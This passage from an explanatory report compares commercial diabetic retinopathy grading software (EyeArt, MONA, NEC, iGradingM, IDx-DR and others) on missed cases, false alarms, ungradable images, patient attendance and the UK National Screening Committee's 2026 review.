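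Counting every missed case equally also affects the ranking. In London, MONA missed about 0.64 pre-proliferative or proliferative cases per 1,000 visits, and EyeArt about 0.10. With equal weights, EyeArt becomes the better choice once a miss is as bad as 13 readings. If missing early maculopathy did no harm, a more serious miss would have to be as bad as roughly 450 readings. A service mainly worried about blindness could therefore reasonably choose MONA at a cost ratio that seems to favour EyeArt.

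If failing to flag an ungradable photograph were as bad as missing referable disease, however, the ratio at which EyeArt overtakes MONA would fall from 13 to about 6.6. In a programme where only 5% of people have referable disease, the ratio would rise to about 36 if the products performed as they did in London.

The reference standard is imperfect too. Some apparent false positives may be disease that the primary grader missed. Correcting this would probably help the products that flag the most, but nobody knows by how much. The difference between EyeArt and NEC is also small enough that chance could affect how they compare. The ratio at which NEC overtakes EyeArt could be 300 or well over 1,000, within the confidence limits of their sensitivities.

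The eight vendors volunteered, and others may have declined because they expected poor results. The calculation also excludes licence prices, which could change the ranking of two products with similar error costs.

### Results from other programmes

Lee and colleagues (2021) found equally large differences between products in the United States. They tested seven algorithms from five companies on photographs from Veterans Affairs hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta. According to the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers, the hospitals' original graders had found 82.2% of cases with any retinopathy, with a specificity of 84.4%. Only one algorithm matched them on both measures, with a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 81.3%. Another found 74.4% of proliferative cases, all of which the original graders had caught. Lee and colleagues did not identify the product behind each result,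 so hospitals cannot use the results to avoid the weakest one.

Before the London comparison, Heydon and colleagues (2021) tested an earlier version of EyeArt on about 30,000 consecutive patients in three English screening programmes. It flagged 95.7% of those with referable disease or ungradable photographs, including every proliferative case, and its specificity was 54%. The version in the London comparison reached 97.8% and 60.2% on the same two measures. The patients were different, so software updates may explain only part of the improvement.

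Scotland and Portugal already use automated grading in routine screening. In Scotland, software called iGradingM reads each set first, and up to three levels of human graders then read the sets it flags. Fleming and colleagues (2024) tested this pathway with 743 photographs chosen to include many difficult cases. A panel of ophthalmologists had judged 583 of them diseased or unreadable and 160 healthy. The reviewers give these results:

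| | Flagged, of 583 | Wrongly flagged, of 160 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGradingM alone | 542 | 61 | 93.0% | 61.9% |
| iGradingM followed by human graders | 541 | 16 | 92.8% | 90.0% |

The human graders removed three-quarters of the false alarms, with a net loss of only one true case. This supports judging triage software mainly on its sensitivity, because later readers can correct a false alarm but rarely see a patient whom the software has cleared. Individual Scottish graders reached 95.8% sensitivity and 75.3% specificity on the same kind of test, so the pathway missed somewhat more disease than a typical grader. In this set, 78% of the photographs were abnormal or unreadable. Far more of the people in ordinary screening are healthy, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the cases that human graders see there.

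Graders differ in how much they trust software. At the University Hospital of Navarre in Spain, four general practitioners began to see a program's suggestion before grading photographs. One agreed with its proposals to refer far more often than another, with agreement scores of 0.87 and 0.23, where 1 is complete agreement. After the change, the doctors passed 13.3% fewer patients to an ophthalmologist, but the share of screened patients who got an appointment for an eye examination rose from 3.1% to 4.7%. The doctors may have become better at choosing whom to refer, but the hospital had no comparison group, and the change came during the pandemic.

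### Unreadable photographs and uncertain predictions

Neither the London study nor the committee's review describes a commercial product that reports the spread of its predictions or uses that spread to defer cases. The reviewers list three possible outputs: disease, no disease and ungradable. From these, a grader cannot tell whether a prediction was nearly certain or close to the threshold. The comparisons above therefore do not test whether the uncertainty measures from the retinopathy experiments would help in a commercial system.

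The ungradable output is a simple form of deferral, and products use it very differently. Human graders could not grade 5,622 sets, and the difference between the two sensitivities in the London table shows what share of these each product flagged for any reason. EyeArt flagged about 96%, NEC 84%, Remidio 51% and MONA 36%. MONA may be able to read some photographs that people cannot, but a service cannot know whether the "no disease" results were right without examining those patients further.

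A product can also fail to analyse too many image sets. In Poschkamp and colleagues' study, the American system IDx-DR could not analyse 438 (28%) of 1,583 complete sets, which staff had taken without widening the patients' pupils. On the rest, its 90.2% sensitivity and 83.0% specificity met both NHS minimums, but those figures exclude more than a quarter of the patients. RetCAD gave a result for all of them.

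The NHS could test deferral by uncertainty without waiting for new products, provided that vendors supplied the scores. It could check whether image sets with scores near the threshold, or with large disagreement between repeated predictions, contained more of the missed cases than a random 10% sample. If they did, graders could focus their quality checks on those sets and keep a smaller random sample to find cases the software got wrong with high confidence.

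### Effects on patients, staff and budgets

The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers concluded that some products meet the criteria for test accuracy, but that the evidence does not meet the criteria for clinical effectiveness or cost-effectiveness. They found no randomised trial from the UK or a similar country, and no study that measured sight or quality of life. They also doubted that a trial of vision loss could detect a difference, because current screening misses few serious cases and retinopathy progresses slowly. Decisions may therefore have to rely on evidence of accuracy, which makes it more important to know which cases a product misses.

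The American studies in the review suggest that software can bring more people to screening. At clinics around San Francisco, the share of patients with diabetes who had a yearly eye test rose from 67.2% to 78.1% in the two years after the clinics introduced IDx-DR. At Johns Hopkins Medicine, clinics that adopted the same system raised their testing rate by 7.6 percentage points more than those that did not, and the rate among Black patients rose by 12.2 points. Neither study assigned clinics at random. The effect probably comes from offering the test during an ordinary doctor's visit, so it may not carry over to England, where a national programme already invites every eligible patient.

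A fast result may also persuade more people to see a specialist. In the San Francisco programme, 35.5% of patients with a positive or ungradable result from the software alone attended the university eye clinic within 90 days, compared with 12.0% of those who waited up to a week for a human grader. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports a similar result from a trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. Of those with referable disease, 35.9% attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks after AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening. A Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗*, adds that the trial was randomised and the researchers want better access to specialist care alongside better screening.

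Differences in attendance this large can outweigh differences in sensitivity. If software misses 15 of 100 people with referable disease and 35.9% of the other 85 attend a specialist, about 31 people reach a clinic. With a perfect test and 18.2% attendance, only 18 would. English patients would not get this benefit under the proposed pathway, because they would still wait for a human grader to confirm a positive result.

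The reviewers found no British cost-effectiveness study published since 2020. The earlier studies, from 2007 to 2017, tested older programs, and wages and software prices have changed since.

The reviewers recommend evaluating the software in the working service, at several screening centres. Like Macdonald and colleagues, they want the evaluation to cover the whole pathway, including how graders respond to the software and what it costs. They also want the programme to keep monitoring each product, because a vendor's update can change its accuracy.

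In May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee asked the public and professional bodies to comment on these conclusions (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). At that point it did not recommend automated grading. The consultation closed on 3 August 2026, and the committee planned to consider the responses before updating its recommendation.
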